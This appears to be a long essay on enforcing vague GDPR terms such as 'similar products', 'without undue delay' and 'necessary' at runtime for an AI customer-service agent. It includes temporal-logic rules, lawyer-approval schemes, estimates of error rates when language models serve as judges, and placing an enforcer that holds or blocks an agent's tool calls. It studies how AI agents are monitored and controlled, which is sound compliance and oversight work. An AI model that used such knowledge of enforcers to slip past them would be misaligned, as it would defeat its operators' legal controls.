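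Waismann held that more precise rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. A legislature could define "large scale" as 10,000 people, but it cannot close a gap that nobody has noticed. The boundary between vagueness and open texture is contested. Waismann called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness, a description that *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises. Ambiguity is usually the easiest to repair. For example, *Closing the Loop* explains that the German Civil Code resolves the ambiguity of a month starting on 31 January by ending it on the last day of February.

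One phrase can have several of these properties. "Without undue delay" is vague about the number of days, requires a judgment about what is "undue", and leaves that judgment to authorities and courts. Hart describes two ways of delegating such decisions. A legislature can require a "fair rate" and have an administrative body specify the rate for each industry before anyone faces a penalty. Or it can require "reasonable care" and let courts decide afterwards, so people may learn what the standard required only after violating it. The first method suits an enforcer much better, because the number is set before the enforcer has to act.

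### The argument that enforcement is impossible

The case against enforcing open-textured provisions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An enforcer needs a verdict on each action it controls before the action takes place.
2. An open-textured term leaves some cases unsettled.
3. In an unsettled case, no test that a program can run is faithful to the law.
4. Therefore, no rule that contains such a term can be both faithful and enforceable.

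Much of the support for the first premise comes from *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022). The specification problem is the difficulty of turning an informal description of what a program should do into exact code. For law, Merigoux distinguishes faults of sentence structure, conflicts between articles, and concepts that lawmakers left open, often on purpose. Drafters can repair the first two by clarifying the text. Open concepts are harder because courts interpret them after a dispute arises, while a programmer must decide in advance how the program will behave for every possible input. Merigoux calls this a fundamental incompatibility between legal systems and software.

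The first premise is true of actions such as sending an email, although a duty with a deadline gives the company some time to find an answer. But judges and tax offices also have to decide unclear cases. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge may not refuse to rule because the law is unclear. Merigoux adds that tax offices program new provisions every year before any court has interpreted them. Unlike a court, a tax office or an enforcer cannot make its answer authoritative, so the answer may turn out to be wrong. That risk is a reason to choose the answer carefully, but the enforcer can still choose one.

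The second premise is also true, but it concerns only some cases. Hart insisted that general terms would be useless without familiar examples that nobody disputes. When the agent tried to send Alice a newsletter the day after she withdrew her consent, no lawyer would have hesitated to say that sending it was prohibited. If the possibility of an unsettled case made a rule unenforceable, rules that use the word "erase" would be unenforceable too, since people can disagree about whether a company has erased an address that survives in a backup or in a language model trained on old emails. By the same reasoning, the company's employees could not follow such rules either.

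How much the second premise matters therefore depends on how often unsettled cases occur. *Closing the Loop* uses the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent to argue that such cases become rarer as courts decide more of them. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its dangerous speed matters more than its recreational use. A later court that faces a motorised scooter with the same two features must reach the same result. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has yet weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way.

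This process is less reliable than the example suggests. *Closing the Loop* itself mentions a US appeals court that treated an earlier ruling on a construction platform as settling whether a dredge was a "vessel". The Supreme Court reversed in 2005 and held that the dredge was one. A program that applied the appeals court's reading would have given the wrong answer without signaling any doubt. Courts in continental Europe generally have no formal rule of binding precedent, as Linna and Linna note, although a consistent line of decisions carries great weight. New technology also keeps producing new cases, and AI agents will probably produce many.

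The third premise depends on what "faithful" means. If a faithful test must give the legally correct answer in every case, no test qualifies, because unsettled cases have no such answer yet. Hublet and colleagues require only an acceptable reading of the law, which may be stricter than the law itself. Many computable tests meet that standard. For example, the ticket seller could treat only live concerts as similar products, and a program could check each offer against the catalogue.

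Li (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Metis AI* that people will always legitimately dispute concepts such as fairness, so these concepts are hard to give the working definitions that AI needs. Even if that is right, it applies mainly to a system that has to make the judgment itself. An enforcer that permits only concert offers does not have to judge similarity, because the company's lawyer has already done so.

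Fixing a reading in advance has a drawback, however. Merigoux describes a legal program as a projection of the law onto one interpretation. A defendant in court can argue for another reading, but a person subject to the program has to accept its designer's. The ticket seller is in a better position than a taxpayer because it chose the reading and applies it to its own agent, but Alice is not. If the seller adopts a narrow reading of when she may demand erasure, the agent will refuse her and every customer like her until somebody complains.

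*Closing the Loop* proposes a different guarantee for open terms, which is that the analysis follows the required steps. In one example, a language model applies a five-factor test from US constitutional law, which includes whether an activity is "economic in nature". A separate program verifies that the analysis covers all five factors in the right order. The paper acknowledges that the program cannot guarantee correct answers, and it presents a design without test results. Likewise, before the email went out, an enforcer could ensure that somebody had assessed whether the opera weekend was similar, but not that the assessment was correct.

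The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that no enforceable rule can match the law exactly where an open term leaves cases unsettled. A rule stricter than the law may still be possible.

### Lawful, arguable and unlawful traces

The remaining choices are easier to see with sets. Take all the traces that the ticket seller's system could produce and divide them into three groups:

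```
L = clearly lawful traces
A = arguable traces
U = clearly unlawful traces
```

Suppose that Alice has neither consented to marketing nor objected to it, and that the company meets every other condition of the exception for existing customers. A trace in which the agent emails her only about next season's concerts belongs to L. If the agent also offers the opera weekend, the trace belongs to A. A single offer of car insurance puts the trace in U, whatever the agent does afterwards.

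Let P be the set of traces that the company's policy permits. The company can draw the boundary of P in several places:

| Position of P | Emails that Alice may receive |
|---|---|
| P ⊆ L | Concerts only |
| L ⊆ P ⊆ L ∪ A | Concerts, and whichever arguable offers the company's chosen reading allows |
| P = L ∪ A | Everything except offers that are clearly not similar |
| P contains part of U | At least some clearly unlawful offers |

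Only the last policy is plainly unfaithful. A sound enforcer for the first policy guarantees that every resulting trace is clearly lawful, without settling what "similar" means. However, the company loses some sales that a court might have allowed.

Of the two erasure rules from the 2023 trial, the one that erases immediately keeps the timing inside L. The one that waits until the thirtieth day probably extends into A, since a court could find that a company with an automatic erase command had no reason to wait.

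A strict policy is not always available, because it can be enforced only if the enforcer has a clearly lawful response in every situation that can arise. The ticket seller can always lawfully refrain from marketing, since no law obliges it to advertise. But suppose Alice asks the company to erase her purchase record, while tax law requires it to keep invoices. The GDPR exempts data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation, but lawyers may disagree about whether her seat preferences are part of the invoice. The company may then breach the GDPR by keeping them or tax law by erasing them. With no clearly lawful option, it has to choose a policy that extends into A.

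Applying a rule strictly can also defeat its purpose. Hart criticised what he called formalism, which means treating certain features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient in every later one. This makes the law predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark". A fixed formula does the same. The damage is small in marketing, but it could be serious if an agent refused every access request that might involve another person's data.

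The three sets also change over time, because each court ruling can move traces from A into L or U. Merigoux suggests that a special court could rule on hypothetical cases submitted by software developers, though its rulings would have less authority than rulings on real events. Such a court could classify the opera weekend before the agent offered it. Until such a court exists, the company's lawyers have to judge which cases are clear, and they may disagree about that too.

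### Fuller's and Dworkin's objections to a settled core

The three-set picture adopts Hart's assumption that legal terms have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked Hart's earlier version. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone determines the core. Fuller would presumably have had little objection to the idea of a penumbra.

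Fuller's second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the second man would be unfaithful to the law. An enforcer whose formula contained the event `sleep(person, station)` would wrongly act against the first man and wrongly ignore the second.

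Both mistakes could occur at the ticket seller. Suppose Alice withdraws her consent to marketing and later asks the agent for next season's programme. The programme is marketing in the ordinary sense, so the consent formula blocks the reply, even though the directive's rule is meant to protect people from *unsolicited* messages. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the agent puts an advertisement in a notice about a cancelled concert and labels the message "service", the formula allows it.

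If Fuller is right, the company cannot find the boundaries of L and U by looking up the words in its list of events. The lawyer has to test each event against the purpose of the provision, and some cases that looked clear will become arguable. Others will stay clear, since Fuller accepts that a noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule aims at quiet or at safety. The company can therefore limit L to traces that are lawful under every plausible purpose of the rule. The harder problem is that an enforcer cannot detect a case like the memorial truck unless somebody has anticipated the relevant detail and included it in the event.

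Ronald Dworkin's objection goes further. He argued, as *Closing the Loop* briefly summarises, that law depends on an interpretation that justifies legal practice as a whole, and not on abstract rules alone. He also held that even hard cases generally have a right answer, which would mean that the arguable zone reflects the limits of lawyers' knowledge rather than a gap in the law. The second premise would then be mostly false, but this would help the enforcer little, because finding the right answer may require moral judgment about the whole legal system.

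Dworkin's theory also casts doubt on cases that the text of a law seems to settle. In one of his best-known examples, a New York case of 1889, a man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit. *Closing the Loop* replies that the people who formalise a law can take its moral justification into account. This is a good answer for principles they can identify in advance, but it does not help when a principle first becomes relevant in a case that the formula already treats as settled.

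### Obstacles that better definitions would not remove

Open texture sometimes gets the blame for problems that have nothing to do with meaning. A program may be unable to observe the relevant fact or control the relevant action, or the duty may have no deadline. One way to tell these apart is to imagine that a court defined the open term precisely tomorrow, and then to see whether the obstacle would remain. Applied to eight GDPR provisions, the test gives these results:

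| Provision | Main obstacle | Effect of a precise definition |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent, Article 7(3) | None, if the software asks before each use of data | None needed |
| Erasure on request, Article 17(1) | Open terms: "undue delay" and some of the grounds for erasure | A fixed period would settle the timing |
| Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | Evaluative standard: the company's interests against the customer's | It would replace the weighing with a rule |
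| Freely given consent, Articles 4(11) and 7(4) | Open term, and pressure on the customer that the log may not show | It would solve only part of the problem |
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Unobservable fact: whether Alice still lives at her address | Little |
| Processing only on instructions, Article 29 | Uncontrollable action: what a hired mailing company does with its copy of the data | None |
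| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Open term "necessary", which hides the deadline | A period in days would settle it |
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Open term "necessary", often combined with a lack of control | It would help only if the software can refuse data |

This sorting differs in places from the one in the 2019 monitoring study by Arfelt and colleagues, which classes accuracy as a provision that requires interpretation. It is clear what a correct address is, but the company does not learn that Alice has moved until someone reports it, and a court ruling on the word "accurate" would not change that.

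The monitor could not check the study's formula for storage limitation, "collected data are eventually deleted", because the formula sets no deadline. The GDPR lets a company keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require, but the formula omits this limit because nobody could say on which day the need ends. The open term therefore caused the missing deadline, and a company can solve both problems by setting a retention period for each purpose.

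### Data minimisation

Data minimisation is the most difficult of the eight. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Arfelt and colleagues expressed this as "if the company collects an item, it eventually uses that item". That formula has no deadline either, so they judged it impossible to monitor, and the 2023 study also classed the provision as unenforceable at runtime.

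The formula represents the provision poorly. Arfelt and colleagues note that it is too strict. An airline may ask passengers on long flights for an emergency contact, which it uses only after an accident, so it will delete most of these contacts without ever using them. The formula is also too lenient. If the ticket seller asks for Alice's date of birth without needing it and uses it once to choose an advertisement, the collection satisfies the formula.

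Adding a deadline would make violations detectable, but it would not give the enforcer a sensible way to prevent them. When Alice fills in the form, the enforcer cannot predict whether the company will use her date of birth within a year, so it cannot determine which data to refuse.

A different formula avoids the prediction:

```
ALWAYS FORALL field, person, purpose.
  collect(field, person, purpose) IMPLIES needed(field, purpose)
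```

Here `needed` stands for a fixed, lawyer-approved table of the kinds of data each purpose requires. Selling a ticket might require a name, an email address and payment details, and a date of birth only if the concert has an age limit. An enforcer can guarantee this rule if the software asks permission before storing each field. It could not have done so in the 2023 trial, because Hublet and colleagues treated collection as an event that the enforcer could only observe. The 2019 study's judgment therefore applies to one formula and does not show that every version of the provision is unenforceable.

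The table does not fix the legal meaning of "necessary". A regulator could find that the ticket seller does not need telephone numbers, even though the table lists them. Opinions may also differ because minimisation can conflict with other aims. For example, a company needs to know its customers' ages to check whether its agent treats older customers fairly. A cautious company can leave out disputed fields if it can still do its work without them.

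Whether data minimisation counts as enforceable depends largely on whether one accepts deciding in advance which data are necessary. Kalinowski and colleagues evidently did, since they list data minimisation among the requirements that software can meet. Deciding in advance suits a web form, where the company chooses the questions, better than a conversation. If Alice tells the agent, without being asked, that her daughter uses a wheelchair, the company has received health data before any enforcer could refuse them. The enforcer can still prevent the agent from storing the remark, but the agent may need it to find the daughter a suitable seat.

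## Choosing how to handle an open-textured term

The table of data that each purpose requires gives the enforcer a definite answer about an open term, because a lawyer decides what "necessary" means before the agent runs. The ticket seller could instead adopt a rule stricter than the law, have a person or a language model decide, or allow the action and review it later. Many provisions need more than one of these five options.

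### A stricter rule

To write a stricter rule, the company first has to work out which reading of the term is strict. The strict reading of "similar" is narrow because the word describes what the company may advertise, while the strict reading of "personal data" is wide because the phrase describes what triggers the company's duties. For "without undue delay", the strict reading is the shortest delay.

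The two erasure rules from the 2023 trial, which Hublet and colleagues call "zealous" and "lazy", mark both ends of that range. In the notation used so far:

```
Zealous:
ALWAYS FORALL item, person.
  erasure_request(item, person) IMPLIES erase(item, person)

Lazy, with a delay of i days:
ALWAYS NOT EXISTS item, person.
  (NOT erase(item, person)) SINCE[i,∞)
    (erasure_request(item, person) AND NOT erase(item, person))
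```

The lazy formula forbids keeping the data once an erasure request is i days old. With i = 0 it is equivalent to the zealous formula, so the company is choosing a value for i. The researchers capped i at 30 because they read Article 12(3) of the GDPR as setting a one-month limit for the erasure. But that paragraph gives the company a month to tell the person what it has done, while Article 17 requires the erasure "without undue delay" and sets no maximum. Thirty days can also be longer than a month, since a request made on 1 February 2027 needs an answer by 1 March, 28 days later.

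Deleting data immediately also causes problems. It leaves no time to check who is asking, so an impostor writing in Alice's name could get her tickets deleted. It also erases data that the company is allowed to keep. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, lists the six grounds on which people can demand erasure, such as when the company no longer needs the data. If Alice has a ticket for next week's concert and asks the agent to delete everything, the company still needs her booking, and erasing it could prevent her from getting in. A delay of two or three days for such checks, with the reason written down, is probably easier to defend than either extreme.

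The strict reading of "similar products" does less damage. It is Degelo's assumption that every customer has objected, which takes one line in Lex: `assume true objectToSimilarEmailMarketing`. The sender loses business from customers who would have welcomed the emails but never ticked a box.

A rule is too strict when the enforcer often blocks actions that a lawyer would have allowed, or when employees start to bypass it, such as by sending offers from their own mailboxes. Customers seldom complain about an email they didn't receive, so the company has to look for wrongly blocked actions itself, by having a lawyer read a sample of the blocked ones.

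### Conflicting duties

No reading can be strict in every respect when one duty requires what another forbids. For example, Alice wants her purchase record erased, but tax law requires the company to keep it. WhyEnf's type checker would reject a policy that combines the zealous formula with a retention rule, because the enforcer would have to both cause and suppress erasures. The company would at least discover the conflict before the system runs.

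The GDPR's exception for data that the law obliges a company to process, one of five that the EDPB lists, resolves the clear part of this conflict. A lawyer can list the items that tax law covers, and the enforcer can erase everything else on request:

```
ALWAYS FORALL item, person.
  erasure_request(item, person) AND NOT must_keep(item)
    IMPLIES erase(item, person)
```

This formula has a gap. It consults the list only at the moment of the request, so it never requires the company to erase the invoice, even after the duty to keep it has ended. Unless a general retention rule already covers the invoice, a second formula has to remember the request:

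```
ALWAYS FORALL item, person.
  retention_ended(item) AND ONCE erasure_request(item, person)
    IMPLIES erase(item, person)
```

Some items remain arguable, such as a note on the invoice about Alice's preferred seats. The company could keep the note and block every use of it except in a tax audit. That reduces the harm to Alice, but storing the note is still processing, so a court might find that the company should have erased it. Such doubts are common. In 2025, 32 data-protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB lists misuse of the exceptions, and legal uncertainty about them, among the seven recurring problems the authorities found.

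Two people's rights can also conflict. For example, the 2023 system leaves out of Alice's copy anything that Bob's consent does not cover. This protects Bob, but Alice may receive less than the GDPR entitles her to. Such a default ranks one right above another, so a lawyer should approve it even if it looks like a technical detail.

### A person's decision as an event

Some terms require a judgment that a company would rather leave to a person. The enforcer can then check that a decision exists without checking whether it is right. The 2023 system treats legal grounds this way. An application executes the instruction `claim_legal_ground`, naming the ground and the data, and the system logs the claim. Hublet and colleagues hold that no program can check whether such a claim is valid, so they leave objections to the person concerned.

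The enforcer is still designed to stop the application from using data without either consent or a claimed ground. It is also designed to prevent a ground claimed for ordinary data from covering data marked as special, such as health data. The claim appears on a dashboard, where the person can see it and object.

The enforcer does not guarantee that the ground exists, or even that anyone considered the matter. A developer writes the instruction once, and the program repeats the claim for every customer. To require real judgment, the event should name the person who decided, and the approval should expire:

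```
ALWAYS FORALL item, person, purpose.
  use(item, person, purpose) IMPLIES
    EXISTS lawyer.
      (NOT approval_withdrawn(purpose))
        SINCE[0,365d] approved(lawyer, purpose)
```

Suppose the ticket seller wants to search purchase histories for touts and relies on its "legitimate interests". A lawyer weighs those interests against the customers', records the reasoning, and approves the purpose through a form that the agent cannot reach. The enforcer permits the searches for a year and then blocks them until somebody renews the approval. Like consent, approval must be an event that the enforcer can only observe.

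Asking a lawyer to decide takes up the lawyer's time and delays the action. Nobody can review every email, so most approvals should cover a whole purpose or product category. Individual decisions suit rare and serious acts, such as refusing an erasure request. The EDPB recommends that legal or compliance teams take part in refusals and postponements. The legal deadline keeps running while the lawyer decides, so the company also has to choose what happens if the lawyer doesn't respond in time. It could have the enforcer alert a second person some days before the deadline and erase the data if neither responds.

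This option has failed if people approve everything without reading it. Typical signs are decisions made within seconds, an approval rate close to 100%, and the same reason pasted into every record. The company can test for this by mixing in a few requests it knows are unlawful.

### A reading fixed in advance

A lawyer can also settle the meaning of an open-textured term once, using regulators' guidance and court rulings, and the engineer can turn the result into a number or a table. The enforcer can then apply the term without further judgment, but the law may change later.

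It did so in November 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the exception for existing customers. Freshfields' *Consent required?*, a law firm's summary, describes the case. A Romanian online news journal offered a free account with some extra articles and a daily newsletter, and sold a subscription with full access. The Romanian data-protection authority fined the journal for emailing the newsletter without the consent that, in its view, the GDPR required. The court decided three points, each of which could change the ticket seller's formulas:

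| Point decided | Effect on the ticket seller's rules |
|---|---|
| A newsletter of useful information is still direct marketing if it promotes a paid service | Concert news labelled "service" may need the label "marketing" |
| Opening a free account can count as a "sale" if paid products finance the free service | The exception may cover people who have an account but never bought a ticket |
| An email that meets the conditions of the exception needs no separate legal basis under the GDPR | The GDPR formula must accept the exception as a ground, or it will block lawful emails |

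The first change makes the seller's rules stricter, and the other two make them looser. The third also shows the limits of regulators' guidance. Some authorities had required a justification under both laws, so a company that built their view into its software was using a reading that the court later rejected. Here the old reading was the stricter one, so companies that followed it lost some marketing but broke no law. The ruling also widened the exception for customers who have not objected, so assuming that every customer has objected now rules out more marketing that would otherwise be allowed.

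The judgment did not settle what "similar" means. Taylor Wessing's *European Court of Justice backs the Advocate General* (2025), another law firm's note, still lists similarity among the questions a sender must answer. The ticket seller might decide that live concerts of any genre are similar to one another, but that hotels, travel and merchandise are not similar to concerts.

Companies can't wait for the courts to answer such questions. In *Sag C-654/23 Inteligo Media* (2025), the CJEU gave its answer more than two and a half years after the Bucharest court decided to refer the case in March 2023. The EDPB lists several more pending cases about erasure. It also suggests that authorities may need to explain what "without undue delay" means for back-up copies, so any time limit a company sets for erasing them is provisional.

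The company should therefore record each reading in a form that makes it easy to revise:

- the provision and the term, with the chosen reading in one sentence
- the guidance or judgment behind it, and the date
- the lawyer who approved it
- the formulas, tables and event definitions that depend on it
- the date or development that should prompt a review

The company should record its event definitions, because they too involve interpretations of the law. For example, the authorities found that some organisations responded to erasure requests by anonymising data ineffectively. If the company defines the event `erase` to include anonymisation, it has taken the position that anonymisation can satisfy an erasure request. The company should also keep interpretations it has replaced, since an authority may ask in 2027 why the agent sent an email in 2026.

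The main continuing work is following new judgments. The chosen reading of the term needs attention when a court contradicts it, when the review date passes without a review, or when a growing number of products fit none of the categories in the table.

### How well language models apply legal terms

A fixed table cannot classify an offer that the agent composes during a conversation, but a language model can compare the offer with Alice's earlier purchase and report an event such as `judged_similar(offer, purchase)`. The formula then requires this event before the agent may send the email. Whether this is acceptable depends on how consistently and accurately models apply open-textured terms such as "similar".

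In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently AI models interpret rules. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and asked five other models whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in more than 85%. One of these two rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". That wording is vaguer than most legislation, so models would probably disagree less about "similar products".

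The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to tell the models to read a rule narrowly by its wording, broadly by its purpose, or according to one of ten maxims that lawyers use. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no such instruction. An operator should therefore put a method of interpretation in the prompt.

The second remedy was to reword the rule. One model applied each of the 12 reading methods in turn, which gave the researchers a panel of 12 interpreters, and a smaller model revised the rule to make them agree. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

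```
D = − Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)
```

P(y) is the share of the panel that gives answer y. D is 0 if the whole panel agrees and 1 if it splits evenly between yes and no. Rewording a rule about minimising threats to humanity lowered its average D from 0.413 to 0.033.

However, a revision can increase agreement while changing a rule's meaning. One original rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revised rule said only that it must not "promote or condone" them, so a response that ignores the subject now complies. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift. A company that let a model revise its legal rules this way could lose part of a duty while its measured consistency improved. He and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended.

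Accuracy needs an outside standard, and court decisions can provide one. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, chose 16 vague concepts from Chinese legislation, such as "dwelling" in the law on theft. Their system, ATRIE, worked in three steps:

1. It searched a database of Chinese judgments for cases that mentioned the concept.
2. A language model selected the cases in which the court explained why the concept did or did not apply, and extracted the reasons.
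3. The model summarised those reasons as an interpretation with examples from both sides.

A model then received the facts of other cases and had to predict whether the court had applied the concept:

| Help given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Official interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court | 72.1% |
| Interpretation by legal professionals | 72.1% |
| Interpretation by ATRIE | 75.0% |

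These figures are less impressive than they look because the courts had applied the concept in about two thirds of the test cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored roughly 67%. But the cases were difficult ones that courts had discussed in detail, and a ticket seller's ordinary offers would be easier. The models in both studies are also far weaker than those available in late 2026. An operator should test a current model on its own cases before relying on these figures.

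The study by Luo and colleagues suggests including example cases in the prompt, because removing them from ATRIE's interpretations reduced performance more than removing any other part tested. Two legal experts rated the machine-written interpretations 7.2 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 7.7 for those written by legal professionals. The researchers want judges to keep the final decision.

### From a guarantee to an error rate

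With a fixed table, the enforcer guarantees that no offer outside the table reaches Alice. With a model, it guarantees only that no offer goes out unless the model has called it similar. The number of unlawful emails then has to be estimated:

```
expected unlawful emails = n · q · a
```

Here n is the number of emails the agent attempts, q is the share that would be unlawful, and a is the share of those that the model lets through. If the agent attempts 10,000 emails a month, of which 5% would be unlawful, and the model misses a tenth of those, the company should expect 50 unlawful emails a month. If the model misses one in a thousand, the company should expect one every two months. If the errors were independent, the chance of a month with no unlawful emails would be about 61%.

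The model's errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model wrongly classifies the opera weekend as similar for Alice, it will probably do so for every customer who bought the same kind of ticket. For standard products, the company can avoid this by having the model classify each product once and a lawyer check the list. The enforcer then applies a fixed reading again, one the model drafted and the lawyer checked.

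For offers composed in conversation, the company has to keep measuring the model's errors. If a lawyer checks 300 randomly chosen approvals and finds no mistake, the true share of wrong approvals is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 approvals a month, that could still mean up to 100 unlawful emails. The company also has to start measuring again whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Measurement cannot show the right answer in arguable cases, where the lawyers themselves may disagree.

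Those cases should go to a person, but a model is a poor judge of which cases they are. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by how far people disagree about concrete cases. Each rater states whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it. If x̄ is the average answer, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", then:

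```
disagreement on the case = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)
```

If three of five lawyers think the seller may advertise the opera weekend and two think it may not, x̄ is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.96. The disagreement falls to 0.64 if they split four to one, and to 0 if all five agree. Averaging the disagreement over many cases gives a score for the rule, which can be compared only with scores from the same cases and raters.

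The researchers also replaced the human raters with a language model playing people with different backgrounds and views. On 20 university speech policies, its scores correlated moderately (0.48) with those from human raters. Directly asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity worked worse. On a second set of policies, designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were in practice, the direct ratings were in nearly the reverse of the intended order. Dong and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Clifford and others, in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time.

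A company can therefore put the same case to several models, or to one model with several reading methods, and look at the answers instead of asking for a confidence rating. It could refer a case to a person when:

- the answers differ
- the case does not resemble any of the examples in the prompt
- a wrong answer would be hard to reverse, as with refusing or carrying out an erasure

The enforcer holds the email in the meantime. A lawyer should also check some of the unanimous answers, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. This review costs money. If the models disagreed about "similar" as often as they did about the 20 most disputed rules in the 2025 study, more than half of the offers would go to a person, and the model would save little work. The company should reconsider this option if the share of offers sent to a person keeps rising or if lawyers increasingly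 overturn the model's approvals. Even a good model will misjudge an offer if the software gives it wrong facts.

### Monitoring with later review

Sometimes a company can't get a judgment in time, and holding the action would do more harm than an occasional mistake. Suppose Alice is standing outside the hall and asks the agent why her ticket doesn't scan. The agent can answer immediately, and the company can review later whether every detail in the reply was "necessary".

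A monitor cannot answer that question by itself, but it can select material for a person to read, such as replies that contain unusual kinds of data, fields that nobody has used for a year, or conversations that ended in a complaint. An enforcer can then ensure that each selected reply reaches a reviewer's list:

```
ALWAYS FORALL reply.
  flagged(reply) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,1d] open_review(reply)
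```

The system cannot make the reviewer read the list carefully. The company should also review some replies at random, because the monitor finds only problems that somebody thought to describe. If 1% of replies are unlawful, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Much rarer violations will usually go undetected, so monitoring alone is a poor choice where one violation could do serious harm.

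Much of the harm from this option falls on customers, because the violation happens before anyone reviews it. The option is easiest to justify where the company can correct the violation afterwards, for example by deleting a remark that the agent should not have stored. It is hard to justify for marketing emails, which the enforcer could have blocked. The review isn't working if the list grows faster than people read it, or if the same mistake keeps recurring because nobody changes the rule, the table or the prompt that caused it.

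### The five options applied to four terms

For "without undue delay", the ticket seller can set a short fixed period and have a lawyer decide on refusals. For "similar products", it can use a table of approved products, as long as it leaves out the arguable ones. For "legitimate interests", a person has to decide on each purpose, because the seller must weigh its interests against its customers'. For "necessary", a table of fields and retention periods is enough for web forms, but free conversation also needs monitoring.

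| Option | "Without undue delay" | "Similar products" | "Legitimate interests" | "Necessary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rule | Erase at once, except for items that the law requires the company to keep | Require consent for all marketing | Never rely on this ground; impractical for finding touts, who would refuse consent | Collect only a name, an email address and payment details |
| Person's decision | A lawyer approves each refusal or postponement | A lawyer approves each new product category | A lawyer approves each purpose for one year | A lawyer approves each new field on a form |
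| Fixed reading | Erase within three days, with a provisional period for back-ups | Allow live concerts only | Allow only purposes that courts or regulators have accepted | Use a table of fields and retention periods for each purpose |
| Language model | Point out requests that may fall under an exception | Judge offers composed in conversation and refer disputed ones | Draft the assessment for the lawyer | Propose which remarks to leave out of stored conversations |
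| Monitoring and review | Report requests that remain open after three days | Review a sample of offers and all complaints | Reassess a purpose when many customers object | List fields that nobody has used for a year |

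## Placing the enforcer between an AI agent and its tools

In the web applications of the GDPR trials, developers wrote the code in advance and could mark each function with its purpose. But the ticket seller's agent decides during a conversation which tool to use and what to write. Its enforcer therefore has to work between the language model and the tools, where those decisions become actions.

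### One email about a refund

Suppose Alice, who withdrew her consent to marketing on 5 March, writes to the agent a week later. The hall has cancelled her concert, and she wants to know when she will get her money back. She also asks the company to delete her telephone number. The system handles her message in six steps:

1. The agent looks up her order and generates a call to the email tool, with her address and a text. The text gives the refund date and then recommends two concerts next season. The software that runs the tools holds the call.
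2. The instrumentation translates the call into events. It matches the address to Alice's customer record, and a classifier labels the text as both service and marketing. This gives two events with the same time, `send_email(Alice, service)` and `send_email(Alice, marketing)`.
3. The trace contains no consent since Alice's withdrawal, so the enforcer orders the software to suppress the marketing event. Both events describe one email, so the software has to hold back the whole message.
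4. The software tells the agent that it did not send the email, names the rule, and suggests sending the refund date without the recommendations.
5. The agent writes a shorter email. The classifier labels it as service only, and the software sends it.
6. Alice confirms that she wants her number deleted, which creates an `erasure_request` event. If nobody has erased the number when the company's three-day limit is about to expire, the enforcer calls the erasure tool itself.

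The closest published system is C-Trace. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) tested it on a shopping agent with a separate tool for marketing emails in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*. Its monitor can forward a call, block it, or redact it, for example by removing a date of birth that a refund does not require. C-Trace keeps one record of only the actions that went ahead, which it uses for later checks, and another that also includes everything the monitor blocked or changed. The ticket seller needs both because a blocked refund notice must not count as sent, but a lawyer looking for wrongly blocked emails must be able to find it.

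### Holding tool calls and issuing them

Two of the enforcer's powers carry over from ordinary software with little change. The first is suppression, or blocking an action, which is possible because the program that executes a tool call can wait for the enforcer's verdict. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with either a check that the coding agent Claude Code runs before each tool call or a gateway between the agent and its tools. Neither requires changing the model.

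The software can also hold a call until a person approves it. After the approval, the software should check the call with the enforcer again before releasing it, since Alice may have withdrawn her consent while the email was waiting.

The enforcer's second power is to cause events. *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule language for agents, can respond to a violation with a "predefined action", which could be a call to the erasure tool. ContrAgent, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), instead prompts the agent to perform the outstanding action, and rejects other actions if the rule requires that one next. This may suit a step that needs the agent's judgment, such as writing an explanation. It is weaker for erasure, because the duty stays unmet if the agent fails to comply.

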